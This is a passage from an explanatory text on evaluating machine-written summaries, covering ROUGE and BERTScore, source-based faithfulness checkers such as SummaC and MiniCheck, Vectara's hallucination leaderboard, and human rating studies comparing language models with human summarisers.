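Their three systems are now obsolete, but the differences between them explain the result. GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) received only the article and an instruction to summarise it in a given number of sentences. BRIO, which had the best reported scores on both CNN/DailyMail and XSum, was fine-tuned separately for each. Like GPT-3, T0 followed instructions, but its training had included both datasets.

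The standard test articles might have been in GPT-3's training data, so Goyal and colleagues collected 100 new CNN articles and 100 new BBC articles from March to June 2022. They asked GPT-3 for three sentences on each CNN article and one on each BBC article, to resemble the references in the two datasets. BRIO had been trained on XSum, where every article is missing its opening sentence, and about 30% of its summaries of the complete BBC articles were obvious failures, including one that began "All images:". Goyal and colleagues replaced these by hand with another of BRIO's candidate summaries or, if none was good enough, removed the article's first sentence and ran BRIO again.

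The researchers recruited 60 people online for each set of articles, from the United States for CNN and from the United Kingdom for the BBC. Three people read each article's summaries and chose the best and the worst, with ties allowed. Participants had no definition of quality to follow, but were asked to think about which summaries they would like to see while browsing the web.

| | CNN: best | CNN: worst | BBC: best | BBC: worst |
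|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 58% | 9% | 57% | 15% |
| BRIO | 36% | 24% | 20% | 56% |
| T0 | 8% | 67% | 30% | 29% |

The percentages show how often a majority of the three raters chose each system. GPT-3 won by more than 20 points on both sets. Raters who put BRIO last on the BBC articles often said its summaries were misleading or wrong, which fits the problems with XSum's references. On the CNN articles, raters complained that T0's summaries were short and missed key points.

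The raters agreed much less about individual articles. They unanimously chose GPT-3 for fewer than 30% of them. For more than 60% of the CNN articles, at least one rater thought BRIO's summary was the best. GPT-3 wrote longer summaries, averaging roughly 68 words on CNN to BRIO's 58, and this may have influenced some of the raters' choices. But its lead is too large to dismiss, and on the BBC articles BRIO's factual errors would have counted against it however long the summaries were.

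The automatic scores came from different articles, because the new ones had no reference summaries. Goyal and colleagues took 500 older test articles from each of four datasets, and added Pegasus, another fine-tuned model. Newsroom, the fourth dataset, is also made up of news articles. These are the ROUGE-L scores, multiplied by 100 as is usual:

| | CNN | Daily Mail | XSum | Newsroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
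| Pegasus | 28.2 | 36.7 | 39.6 | 35.7 |
| BRIO | 31.4 | 39.2 | 41.0 | not available |
| T0 | 28.5 | 34.0 | 35.8 | 21.4 |
| GPT-3 | 24.7 | 28.1 | 20.6 | 22.2 |

GPT-3 was 6.7 points behind BRIO on CNN, 11.1 behind on the Daily Mail and 20.4 behind on XSum. It scored below the published results of a program that copies an article's first three sentences. BRIO also led on BERTScore, by 0.864 to 0.858 on CNN and 0.901 to 0.869 on XSum. A researcher in 2022 who looked only at these numbers would have concluded that GPT-3 was poor at summarising news.

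### Why the fine-tuned systems scored higher

Fine-tuned systems learn to write like the references. One sign of this is the share of a summary's words that do not appear in the article. This share is about 17% in the CNN references and 36% in the XSum references. BRIO's share rose in the same way, from 12% on the new CNN articles to 25% on the BBC ones, while GPT-3's was 16% on both. The instruction changed the length of GPT-3's summaries but apparently had little effect on their style.

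The CNN summaries also differed in what they included. For an article about mortgages, BRIO's summary began with the average rate for the week ending June 2, "5.09%". GPT-3's summary gave no exact rates, but mentioned that rates were well above last year's and that the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates to control inflation. A reader could reasonably prefer either summary, but BRIO's has more of the names and numbers that a CNN reference is likely to contain.

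The Newsroom results are the best evidence for this explanation. Newsroom was the only one of the four datasets missing from T0's training, and the only one on which T0 scored below GPT-3 on ROUGE-L. A version of Pegasus fine-tuned on Newsroom scored more than 13 points above both.

Human writers would have had the same trouble as GPT-3. *References Matter* scored people's summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles against other people's summaries of the same articles, and the average ROUGE-L was only 28.5, lower than BRIO's scores of 31.4 and 39.2. The comparison is loose, because the articles and references differ, but it suggests that a fine-tuned system can resemble a dataset's references more closely than another person's summary would. A very high ROUGE score may therefore reflect imitation of the references rather than better summarising.

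Goyal and colleagues also tried metrics that need no reference at test time, but none ranked the systems as people did on both kinds of article. Several gave GPT-3 low scores for factual accuracy on CNN articles, although Goyal and colleagues rarely found factual errors in its summaries. The old references still influenced these metrics, because some were trained on them as examples of correct summaries and researchers had developed others by studying the mistakes of fine-tuned models.

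Goyal and colleagues also asked GPT-3 for summaries about particular people or organisations named in the CNN articles, and raters preferred these to a fine-tuned competitor's in nearly 70% of cases. Its results were mixed for broader aspects, such as who the defendant was. For an article about an investigation of Donald Trump, it listed the FBI and the Department of Justice among the defendants. Raters did not assess the summaries of broader aspects, so the evidence is only a few examples.

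Goyal and colleagues studied only English news, and they note that readers of specialised texts might prefer a model fine-tuned for the subject. Their result shows that ROUGE can fail badly when one system has learned from the references and another has not, but it does not make every ROUGE comparison worthless.

### The case for keeping them

These metrics have practical advantages. ROUGE runs on an ordinary computer and costs almost nothing, so a developer can score thousands of summaries after every change to a model. The same texts and settings always give the same score, so another laboratory can check a result years later. ROUGE is also fairly easy to adapt to other languages if the program can split the text into words sensibly. BERTScore needs a language model, but the model is small by current standards, and anyone can download it and keep the same version.

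These scores can also be informative among systems with similar training and style. If two models were fine-tuned on the same data and write at the same length, differences in style are less likely to drive the score, and a large gap may well reflect a difference in how well they select content. On CNN/DailyMail, for example, ROUGE-L ordered the systems in the 2023 news study fairly well by relevance. But when systems are similar in quality, their scores are often too close for ROUGE to rank them reliably.

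Using more references helps, at least with older systems. When *References Matter* took the best match among several references, ROUGE needed five to ten references for its rankings to be as stable as BERTScore's with one. On summaries by four newer language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, the study found little or no correlation between the metrics and human ratings of individual summaries, and adding references did not help. The four models had very similar ratings, with average relevance between 4.07 and 4.26 out of 5, so there was little difference for a metric to detect. However, people increasingly want to use metrics to compare models that are this similar.

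### Use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use these metrics. In a sample of recent conference papers on summarisation, *References Matter* found ROUGE in 79% and BERTScore in 44%. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG*, used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 papers on text generation published between 2020 and 2025. ROUGE and BERTScore still dominated the automatic evaluation of summaries. About 95% of all the papers used an automatic metric, and newer metrics usually appeared alongside the old ones.

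Yang and colleagues call this "metric inertia". They attribute part of it to the datasets, which usually provide one reference per document and so make overlap quick to calculate. Habit seems to matter too. The 50 papers they checked by hand explained which quality a metric was supposed to measure in only 21% to 36% of mentions. Papers on summarisation often reported ROUGE and BERTScore alongside ratings of coherence, fluency and relevance, as if the metrics measured overall quality.

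The pattern is a little different for summaries of speech, such as meetings and podcasts. *Summarizing Speech* (2025), a survey of this field, found that the use of BERTScore and a similar metric grew until 2023 and then declined. By 2025, language models used as judges were the second most common evaluation method.

For open-ended writing, Yang and colleagues advise researchers to make ROUGE a secondary measure, add or substitute a metric that compares meaning, and state which quality each metric is meant to capture. They also warn against using word overlap as evidence of factual consistency. This advice is sensible and would help Summary B in the sleep example. But BERTScore, one of the replacements they recommend, would probably still give Summary A a high score.

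## Checking a summary against its source

Anyone who compared Summary A with the counselling session would notice the missing denial, but ROUGE and BERTScore don't use the session. Other metrics compare a summary with its source. They need no reference summary, so developers can run them on documents that nobody has summarised. Most measure faithfulness, and a few also measure coverage.

### Entailment models

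A text entails a sentence if anyone who accepts the text should also accept the sentence. "Four people came and one left early" entails "Somebody left early" but not "The meeting was dull". Researchers train models on large collections of labelled pairs like these to estimate how likely one text is to entail another.

SummaC, from 2022, applies such a model to summaries. It splits the text into sentences and combines the scores for pairs of sentences, as Song, Su and colleagues explain in *FineSurE* (2024). The simplest version scores each summary sentence against every source sentence, keeps the best score, and averages these best scores over the summary. Suppose a client says three things and a model writes a two-sentence summary. The entailment scores (invented here) might be:

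| What the client said | "Client wakes early most days." | "Client reports suicidal thoughts." |
|---|---|---|
| "I wake at four almost every morning." | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| "I haven't had any thoughts of suicide." | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| "My sister is staying until Friday." | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Best score | 0.94 | 0.02 |

The summary scores 0.48, the average of 0.94 and 0.02. The false sentence shares most of its important words with the client's denial, but a good entailment model scores it near zero because the denial doesn't imply it.

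Comparing a summary with single source sentences works poorly when the evidence is spread across several. *MiniCheck* (2024) gives an example from an interview about airlines. One speaker says that some airlines will blame factors outside their control, such as weather and labour problems. The other replies that "those are in their control", but then adds, "Weather, I understand. Labor: Come on, airlines". The summary says that airlines consider both factors beyond their control, "but experts disagree", when the second speaker disagrees only about labour. A program that compares single sentences could easily match the summary to that speaker's first remark and miss the second.

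AlignScore compares each summary sentence with a longer passage and was trained on 4.7 million examples. The largest MiniCheck model was trained on only about 35,000, but outperformed AlignScore by four percentage points on average. Its training data combined 21,000 ordinary entailment pairs with about 14,000 artificial examples, some of which require combining information from different sentences. To make these, GPT-4 wrote pairs of sentences that support a fact only when read together, and then a document containing them. Leaving out one sentence of a pair produced a similar document that no longer supported the fact.

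### Questions and answers

Another approach is to turn the summary into questions. A program might generate the question "What thoughts does the client report?" from "Client reports suicidal thoughts". It then answers the question once from the summary and once from the source. If the answers differ, the summary probably contains an error.

QuestEval, from 2021, also works in the other direction, generating questions from the source and trying to answer them from the summary. If the source gives an answer to "Who is staying with the client?" and the summary doesn't, the summary has left something out. This makes question answering one of the few older approaches that can measure coverage without a reference.

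Each step can introduce errors. The program may generate a vague question, find the wrong answer, or treat "four in the morning" and "4 a.m." as different answers. It also has no obvious way to tell whether a question matters. A long session could produce dozens of questions about the sister's visit, and a good clinical note would omit the answers to most of them.

### Splitting a summary into claims

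The third approach is to break the summary into short claims and check each one. FActScore, from 2023, does this for biographies written by language models. According to *MiniCheck*, a biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 facts, and FActScore checks each fact against five documents, which makes 130 to 205 checks per biography.

For a summary, the results give the two fractions from the library example, except that faithfulness now counts claims instead of sentences:

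faithfulness = supported claims / all claims in the summary

coverage = key facts kept / key facts in the source

Suppose the summary of a counselling session makes ten claims and the session supports eight of them. The therapist has listed twelve key facts from the session, and the summary includes six. Faithfulness is then 8/10, or 0.8, and coverage is 6/12, or 0.5.

If this summary is replaced with the single sentence "The client has been sleeping badly", faithfulness rises to 1/1 because the only claim is correct. But coverage falls to 1/12, or 0.08, and the therapist learns almost nothing. Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving What Matters*, found a similar result when eight models summarised 445 contracts. GPT-4o scored highest for faithfulness to individual facts (1.00) and lowest for coverage (0.06). Even the model with the best coverage included only 0.20 of the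 facts, since a summary of a long contract has to leave most of them out. But GPT-4o included less than a third as many as that model, and a ranking by faithfulness alone would have put it first.

The size of the unit also affects the score. The sentence about airlines contains four claims: airlines blame weather, airlines blame labour problems, experts disagree about weather, and experts disagree about labour problems. Only the third is wrong. Counting claims gives a faithfulness of 3/4, while counting sentences gives 0/1.

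FineSurE, a method developed by Song and colleagues, checks a summary sentence by sentence. A language model, usually GPT-4 in their tests, reads the source and assigns each summary sentence to one of nine categories: seven types of error, "other error" or "no error". In a separate step, the model decides whether the summary contains each fact on a list of key facts, and gives the numbers of the sentences where it appears. The output therefore shows an editor which sentences to correct and which facts to add.

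Splitting a summary into smaller units doesn't always make the check more accurate. *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* (2025) found that a detector giving one score to a whole summary missed small invented details, and that checking the summary in segments helped considerably. *MiniCheck* split single sentences into their separate facts. This raised GPT-4's accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, changed the smaller detectors' accuracy by between −3.3 and +1.2 points, and cost two to four times as much. Checking sentence by sentence may therefore be enough to find most errors, although splitting a sentence helps show which part is wrong.

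### Unsupported but true

A claim can be true even if the source doesn't support it. For example, the "2016" that a fine-tuned model added when summarising the story about Zac Goldsmith was factually correct but not faithful to the source. A summary can also be faithful but factually wrong, as when it repeats an article's claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Lyon.

FActScore checks biographies against outside documents, so it measures factuality. The same procedure measures faithfulness when the source is the only document checked against. HKU Business School's *Beware AI's Tall Tales* tested 37 models in Chinese and found that most did better on faithfulness than on factuality.

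Whether a summary can include a true statement that its source doesn't support depends on how the summary will be used. A digest of a malaria study might add that mosquitoes spread the disease. An editor can confirm this in a textbook, and some readers will need the explanation. A strict faithfulness metric would still count it as an error, so a publisher that welcomes background information would have to adjust the scoring to allow it.

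A counselling note has to be checked against the session it summarises. Suppose a client mentions that her doctor has prescribed sertraline, and the summary says, "Client takes sertraline for depression." Sertraline is an antidepressant, but doctors also prescribe it for panic disorder and obsessive-compulsive disorder. A textbook can confirm what the drug does, but only the session can show why this client takes it or what she told her therapist. Even if she does take it for depression, a later reader would wrongly believe that she had talked about depression in the session.

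### How well the detectors work

*LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 metrics with human ratings on seven datasets, including long scientific, government and legal documents. Word overlap correlated weakly or even negatively with the ratings. Language models and metrics built for specific tasks matched the ratings much more closely, especially on the quality of the writing, but success there is little evidence that they can find a false claim.

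LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark introduced in *MiniCheck*, directly tests how well models check claims against a source. It combines ten datasets in which people judged whether a document supports a claim. Nearly all the claims come from ordinary model output, without planted errors. Four of the datasets contain summaries. Two have fine-tuned systems' summaries of CNN/DailyMail and XSum articles, and two have language models' summaries of interviews and meetings.

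Most claims are supported, so a detector could reach high accuracy by approving everything. The benchmark avoids this by using balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims that the detector approves and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. Approving everything, or guessing at random, gives 50%.

| | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | Interviews | Meetings | All ten datasets |
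|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 66.7 | 76.5 | 71.4 | 79.9 | 75.3 |
| MiniCheck (largest) | 69.9 | 74.3 | 73.6 | 77.3 | 74.7 |
| AlignScore | 52.4 | 71.4 | 69.2 | 72.6 | 70.4 |
| SummaC (simplest) | 51.1 | 61.5 | 69.5 | 71.0 | 67.9 |
| QAFactEval (questions) | 54.3 | 62.1 | 61.3 | 65.7 | 66.5 |

The MiniCheck model was nearly as accurate as GPT-4. Checking all 13,000 test claims cost 24 cents with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. But none of the detectors was very accurate on summaries, and three performed close to chance on CNN/DailyMail.

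A detector with an average accuracy of 75% can badly distort a model's measured error rate. If 40 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, and the detector is right 75% of the time on both supported and unsupported claims, it catches 30 of the 40 unsupported claims but also flags 240 of the 960 supported ones. Only one flag in nine is correct, and the measured error rate is 27% instead of 4%. A second model with twice the true error rate, 8%, would have a measured rate of 29%. The detector ranks the two models correctly but makes a large difference between them look trivial. If it also flagged one model's writing style slightly more often, the order could easily reverse.

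Results were better on FRANK, an older collection of 2,246 news summaries by nine systems. Song and colleagues report that FineSurE with GPT-4 had a balanced accuracy of 86% when it judged whether individual sentences contained errors. It was much worse at naming the type of error, with an average accuracy of 42%. For whole summaries, FineSurE's faithfulness scores had a correlation of 0.83 with human scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement. BERTScore's correlation was 0.01, but a trained version of SummaC also reached 0.83 and QAFactEval reached 0.84, so FineSurE had no clear advantage over those two.

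The same trained version of SummaC had a balanced accuracy of only 65% on the CNN/DailyMail summaries in LLM-AggreFact and 55% on XSum. Part of the difference comes from the measures, because a detector can rank summaries well and still have a poor cut-off between "supported" and "unsupported". The errors may also have been easier to find in FRANK, whose summaries come from older systems. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of detection methods, argues more generally that the way a benchmark is built determines which errors detectors are tested on, and so limits what their scores can show about other errors.

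Newer language models detect errors better than GPT-4 did. In the FRANK tests, GPT-4o raised FineSurE's balanced accuracy to 92%. But newer models also write the summaries, and their remaining mistakes may be subtler than those in FRANK, so high accuracy on FRANK doesn't guarantee high accuracy on their summaries.

The human labels are another source of doubt. FRANK's three annotators agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so some of a detector's apparent mistakes may be mistakes in the labels. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) investigates this possibility by having GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash look for unsupported content in summaries, explain each decision and quote the offending words. People then made the final decisions. This can reveal errors that the original annotators overlooked, but people who read a persuasive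 explanation before deciding may agree with it too readily.

### A public leaderboard

Vectara, which sells software for answering questions from a customer's own documents, runs the best-known ranking of models by hallucination in summaries. It has run the leaderboard since 2023 and tested more than 160 models.

The original test used 1,000 documents. By late 2025 the leading models had such similar scores that Vectara replaced it with a harder set of about 7,700 articles. The articles cover ten fields, including law, medicine, sport and technology, and the longest have 32,000 tokens. About half are relatively simple, such as a news article about panic attacks, and the rest are more complex, such as a manual on how an electronic device starts up. The collection is not public, which makes it harder for developers to train on the test but also prevents outsiders from checking the results.

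Each model receives the same instructions, which are to use only the passage, make no inferences, and keep the summary to at most 20% of the passage's length. Vectara's own detector, HHEM, then scores the summary between 0 and 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, and the hallucination rate is the percentage of such summaries.

This rule treats a summary with one doubtful detail the same as one that is mostly invented. It also puts longer summaries at a disadvantage. If 1% of a model's claims are unsupported and the errors are independent, a summary with 10 claims has about a 10% chance of containing at least one error, and a summary with 30 claims has a 26% chance. Vectara publishes each model's average summary length but doesn't adjust the ranking for it.

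Refusals don't count towards the hallucination rate. A model that refuses 200 of 1,000 articles and hallucinates on 40 of the remaining 800 gets a rate of 5%, the same as a model that summarises all 1,000 and hallucinates on 50. Vectara therefore also reports an answer rate, which is 80% for the first model and 100% for the second. Its list of the top 25 models at launch included only those that answered at least 95% of the time.

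When the new test launched, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, a much more capable model that Google had just released, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were also above 10%. All of these models now have successors. The surprising order may be because models trained to reason at length add more inferences of their own, which the instruction forbids. It could also partly reflect summary length or detector errors, and the ranking alone isn't enough to identify the cause. Nor does it show that the small model writes more useful summaries, because the leaderboard doesn't measure coverage.

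Vectara has a commercial interest in the results. It sells HHEM and a program that corrects hallucinations, and its announcement of the new leaderboard ends by recommending both. The company also chooses the documents, supplies the detector and sometimes competes. In August 2025, one of its models was in fifth place on the old version of the *Hallucination Leaderboard*. None of this shows that the company has manipulated the ranking.

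Vectara's researchers have acknowledged problems with existing detectors, and in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) they describe an alternative called FaithJudge. A language model reads several other models' summaries of the same source, in which people have marked the hallucinations, and then judges the new summary. Its judgements agreed better with people's, probably because the marked examples show where models tend to go wrong on that particular text. But people must first annotate summaries of every source, so FaithJudge suits a fixed benchmark better than a clinic with new sessions to summarise every day.

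### Why omissions are harder to find

A checker can look for invented facts by comparing each claim in the summary with the source. Omitted facts aren't in the summary, so checking for them also requires a list of what it should have contained, and someone has to decide what goes on that list.

Once the list of key facts exists, checking a summary against it is fairly manageable. Song and colleagues tested FineSurE on REALSumm, a set of 2,500 news summaries in which people had marked whether each key fact was present. FineSurE's agreement with the human labels was 0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha, almost the same as the annotators' agreement with each other, 0.66.

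Writing the list is the harder part. FineSurE's coverage scores for individual summaries had a correlation of 0.69 with the human scores when it used the human list, and 0.57 when it used a list written by GPT-4. The first figure is somewhat inflated because the human scores were based on the same list. The second is closer to what a developer could expect on new documents, which have no human list. Song and colleagues think people are best suited to writing the list because they understand the priorities of fields such as medicine or sales.

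A language model can also extract the key facts from a reference summary, but the list will then lack whatever the reference left out. Fahimi and colleagues instead had GPT-4.1 extract 20 to 100 facts directly from each document and label them as main points or supporting details. They used these labelled facts to score how well a summary preserves the main points. This method doesn't need a reference, but it measures every other model against GPT-4.1's selection and labelling of the facts.

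Two competent people can also disagree about which facts are key. In the counselling example, the summary kept six of the therapist's twelve key facts. A colleague might think only eight of the twelve belong in a note, including all six that the summary kept. Coverage for the same summary would then be 6/8, or 0.75, instead of 0.5.

Omissions can even distort checks for hallucinations. Fahimi and colleagues asked five models to summarise groups of related documents in 100 words. A language model then scored the summaries, giving higher scores for fewer hallucinations. The average score was about five points lower, on a ten-point scale, than for summaries of single documents. Fahimi and colleagues attribute the difference to the judge model, which apparently treated missing details as unsupported claims. They did not run a controlled experiment to isolate the cause, so real errors may explain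 some of the difference.

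## Human ratings and the dispute over whether models match human writers

Faults in human ratings carry over to the metrics that researchers check against them. The result of a human evaluation depends heavily on the raters' task and on which human summaries they see. A 2023 study found that people preferred models' summaries to human ones, while a 2026 study found the reverse, even though its models were much stronger.

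### What raters have to do

In the simplest design, a rater reads two summaries of the same document and picks the better one. This is quick, and raters don't need to learn a scale. But each rater decides what "better" means, and a narrow win counts as much as a large one.

With Likert ratings, the rater scores each quality separately on a short fixed scale, usually 1 to 5, so a summary can score high for readability and low for completeness. One rater's 3 may be another's 4, so evaluators often describe what the points on the scale mean. In the 2026 study *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, a summary gets 3 for faithfulness if it is mostly accurate but has "one or two statements that are imprecise or weakly supported".

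A rater can also rank all the summaries. Ranking six gives 15 pairwise comparisons (6 × 5 / 2), but the rater has to keep six similar texts in mind.

Checking content units leaves the rater much less to decide. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, split each reference summary into short facts, such as "the library will close" and "it will close in June". Raters then marked whether each fact appeared in a model's summary. The basic score is

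f = facts included / facts in the reference.

A longer summary has room for more facts. When a summary's length L exceeds the reference's length R, an adjusted score therefore multiplies f by a penalty, in which k sets the strength:

adjusted score = f × e^((1 − L/R)/k).

On CNN/DailyMail, a system called GSum averaged 78 words and included 44% of the facts, while one called GLOBAL averaged 56 words and included 36%. Their adjusted scores were almost equal, at 35 and 34.

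This method has the same weakness as ROUGE, because a summary can score well only by resembling the reference. *QAPyramid* (2024) also points out that annotators divide the same reference into different units, which makes results harder to reproduce.

The design of a human evaluation can reverse its result. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, raters scored summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles on a scale of 1 to 5. They were shown the article in one condition but not in the other. The table compares these ratings with the unadjusted unit scores.

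| | Rating without the article | Rating with the article | Share of facts included |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.72 | 3.76 | 0.27 |
| BART (fine-tuned) | 3.58 | 3.52 | 0.37 |
| BRIO (fine-tuned) | 3.51 | 3.49 | 0.43 |
| T0 | 3.33 | 3.24 | 0.30 |
| Dataset references | 2.85 | 2.94 | – |

GPT-3 had the highest ratings but included the fewest facts from the references. BRIO, which had learned from CNN/DailyMail references, included the most.

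The ratings also barely changed when raters couldn't see the article. Across 12 fine-tuned systems, average scores with and without the article correlated at 0.93. Scores given with the article correlated with summary length at 0.88. Nobody can judge coverage without the article, so the raters were probably rewarding length and style to some extent, though some summaries may be better in ways that raters can see with or without the article.

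### How much raters agree

The usual measure of agreement between raters is Krippendorff's alpha (α). Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the disagreement observed and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance.

Suppose two raters each decide whether ten summaries are faithful. Both answer yes for seven summaries and no for one, and they disagree about the other two, so the observed disagreement, Dₒ, is 0.2. Their 20 answers are 16 yeses and 4 noes. The disagreement expected by chance, Dₑ, is the probability that two answers drawn at random from the 20 would differ, which is 2 × 16 × 4 / (20 × 19), or 0.34. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.2/0.34, or 0.41. The raters agreed on 80% of the summaries, but they would have agreed on about 66% by chance because most of the answers were yes. For Likert ratings, the calculation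 can treat a 1 against a 5 as a larger disagreement than a 4 against a 5.

An alpha near 0 means that raters agree no more than they would by chance, and a negative value means that they agree less. At 0.5, they disagree half as much as expected by chance, so they share some idea of quality, but one rater's score is a poor guide to another's. At 0.8, they disagree only a fifth as much as expected, and individual scores are fairly dependable. Statistics How To's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability Estimate* quotes Krippendorff as saying that researchers customarily require 0.8 and that 0.667 is the lowest limit even for tentative conclusions.

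Ratings of summaries often fall short of this. The 1-to-5 ratings in *Revisiting the Gold Standard* had alphas between 0.22 and 0.35, compared with 0.75 for the content units. In *Artemis* (2020), judges who selected the content for a summary reached 0.46. Likert ratings can reach much higher values. In *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025), those for meeting summaries reached 0.84 for factuality and 0.76 for relevance.

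An average rating can still be useful when alpha is low. If the disagreements are random, averaging over hundreds of documents removes much of their effect. But if raters want different things from a summary, the average depends on who the raters are. A high alpha doesn't rule out a bias that raters share, such as a preference for longer summaries.

### The 2023 study: "almost dead"

In *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, Pu, Gao and Wan (2023) collected 50 recent documents for each of five tasks: summarising single news articles, groups of news articles, dialogues and computer code, and summarising English news in Chinese. They compared summaries by GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with those by one or two fine-tuned models and with a human reference summary.

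For each task, two graduate students chose the better summary overall from each pair. Most tasks had six competing summaries, so each student made 15 choices per document and 750 in total. The language models beat both the human references and the fine-tuned models on all five tasks. Agreement between the students was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.558, which *CADS* (2024) describes as a measure for two raters who sort items into categories.

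Pu and colleagues then had annotators count the sentences with hallucinations in GPT-4's summaries and in the human ones.

| | Single news | Multiple news | English to Chinese | Dialogue | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8 | 5 | 16 | 5 | 9 |
| Human reference | 13 | 62 | 15 | 15 | 46 |

Two tasks, summarising multiple news articles and summarising code, account for 108 of the 151 human errors. Most errors in those tasks (73% and 89% respectively) were additions to the source rather than contradictions of it. Pu and colleagues concluded that most conventional research on summarisation was no longer necessary. In a sample of 100 recent papers, they found that about 70% mainly proposed a new summarisation method.

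The human references were weak. For the news and dialogue tasks, Pu and colleagues took them from the same sources as the older datasets. One reference is a string of headlines that includes "Families Desperately Wait For News Of Missing Loved Ones In Turkey". For the Chinese references, a linguistics student corrected Google translations of the English ones. The study is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 wrote better summaries than the references then available, but it provides little evidence of how well people can summarise when asked to do it well. Pu and colleagues wrote that future references would have to come from human experts.

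### The 2026 study: "not dead yet"

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues published *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* in June 2026. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5 on five datasets:

- CNNSum, which contains long excerpts from Chinese novels
- SciNews, which pairs scientific papers with news articles about them
- DiverseSumm, which contains groups of news articles about the same event
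- VISTA, which pairs recorded conference talks with the abstracts of the papers
- EurLexSum, which contains European Union laws and their official summaries in 24 languages

Three crowd workers evaluated the summaries for each of 1,820 documents. They saw the source and six summaries in random order, and didn't know that one was a human reference. They scored each summary from 1 to 5 for informativeness (coverage), faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, then ranked all six.

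The human references won between 66% and 90% of their pairings with the models. They scored higher for informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT and Claude scored higher for coherence. The score differences behind these high win rates were fairly modest. On a subset of 120 documents, the human references scored 0.34 to 0.45 points above the average model for informativeness, depending on the dataset, and 0.29 to 0.38 points above it for faithfulness. The models scored 0.05 to 0.12 points higher for coherence.

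Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues also collected the new human summaries described earlier, which cover the same 120 documents. These scored 0.39 to 0.51 points higher than the models' summaries for informativeness and 0.32 to 0.45 points higher for faithfulness. The crowd workers who wrote them had up to two hours per document and could consult reference works.

Four automatic checks supported the raters' view of accuracy. FaStFact, SAFE, FActScore and VeriScore each compared a summary's claims with the source and with web pages. On all four, human references scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher than model summaries, on a scale from 0 to 1. The checks are not fully independent, because GPT-5.4 extracted and checked the claims in all of them. A web search could also return the published reference itself, which would support its own claims.

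Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues repeated the checks without the web, which removes this second problem. The human references still led by about 0.06 on four datasets, but on SciNews they fell 0.05 below the average model, probably because science journalists add background that is not in the paper. The human lead on SciNews therefore depends on whether true additions count as errors.

The study also found that the models used a less varied vocabulary and simpler sentence structures than the human writers, followed the order of the source more closely and condensed it less. The five models also wrote in similar styles. These differences don't show that the models' summaries were worse. A less varied vocabulary suits a legal summary, for example, because it should keep repeating defined terms.

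In a small but more worrying demonstration, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues had the five models write abstracts of the researchers' own paper and found eight errors. Claude's abstract, for example, gave Cohen's kappa as the measure of agreement, but the study had used Krippendorff's alpha. The demonstration covered only one document, and the researchers judged the abstracts themselves, but a reader would be unlikely to notice such a mistake without checking the paper.

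### Which human summaries the models faced

| | Pu and colleagues | Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250, mainly news, dialogue and code | 1,820, including novels, papers and laws |
| Human summaries | Mainly website text, with one set translated by machine | Dataset references, plus 120 new summaries |
| Raters | Two graduate students per task | Three selected crowd workers per document |
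| Raters' task | Choose the better of two | Give four scores, then rank six |
| Models | GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | Five models from 2026 |

The quality of the human summaries explains the opposite results better than progress in the models, which can't account for the stronger models doing worse against people. Several studies have tested this explanation. In *Element-aware Summarization with Large Language Models* (2023), raters scored GPT-3's news summaries above nearly all the datasets' original references but below new human summaries written to a higher standard. The models in *Can Large Language Model Summarizers Adapt to Diverse Scientific Communication Goals?* (2024) took 83% of the votes for best summary of a scientific paper. The study does not claim that the models were superior, because the human summaries came from reviews of the papers and had a different purpose.

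Some of the "human" references in the 2026 study are also questionable, because language models helped produce them. Wei, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *CNNSum*, explain that models first summarised each chapter of a novel, and annotators then selected, merged and rewrote the results. The comparison on novels is therefore between a person with a model's help and a model alone. DiverseSumm's references are lists of questions and answers rather than summaries. Huang, Laban and colleagues (2023), in *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights*, had GPT-3.5 generate them for each group of articles, and people then checked them. Somebody would have had to turn these lists into prose before raters could fairly compare them with ordinary summaries.

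The newly written summaries matter because people wrote them without AI tools. They led the models on both datasets by at least as much as the original references had, so the odd references probably don't explain the human lead. But this test covered only 24 documents per dataset. New human summaries also don't always beat a model's. In the 2023 news study, the freelance writers only tied with one.

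### Who the raters were

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues screened 787 crowd workers by requiring their scores on 20 sample documents to correlate with an expert's, and 167 passed. The researchers later removed raters whose scores differed too much from the rest. Alpha for the remaining ratings was between 0.70 and 0.84, which is high for summarisation, partly because the researchers had selected people who agreed. If the expert for a dataset had unusual tastes, the selected raters would tend to share them.

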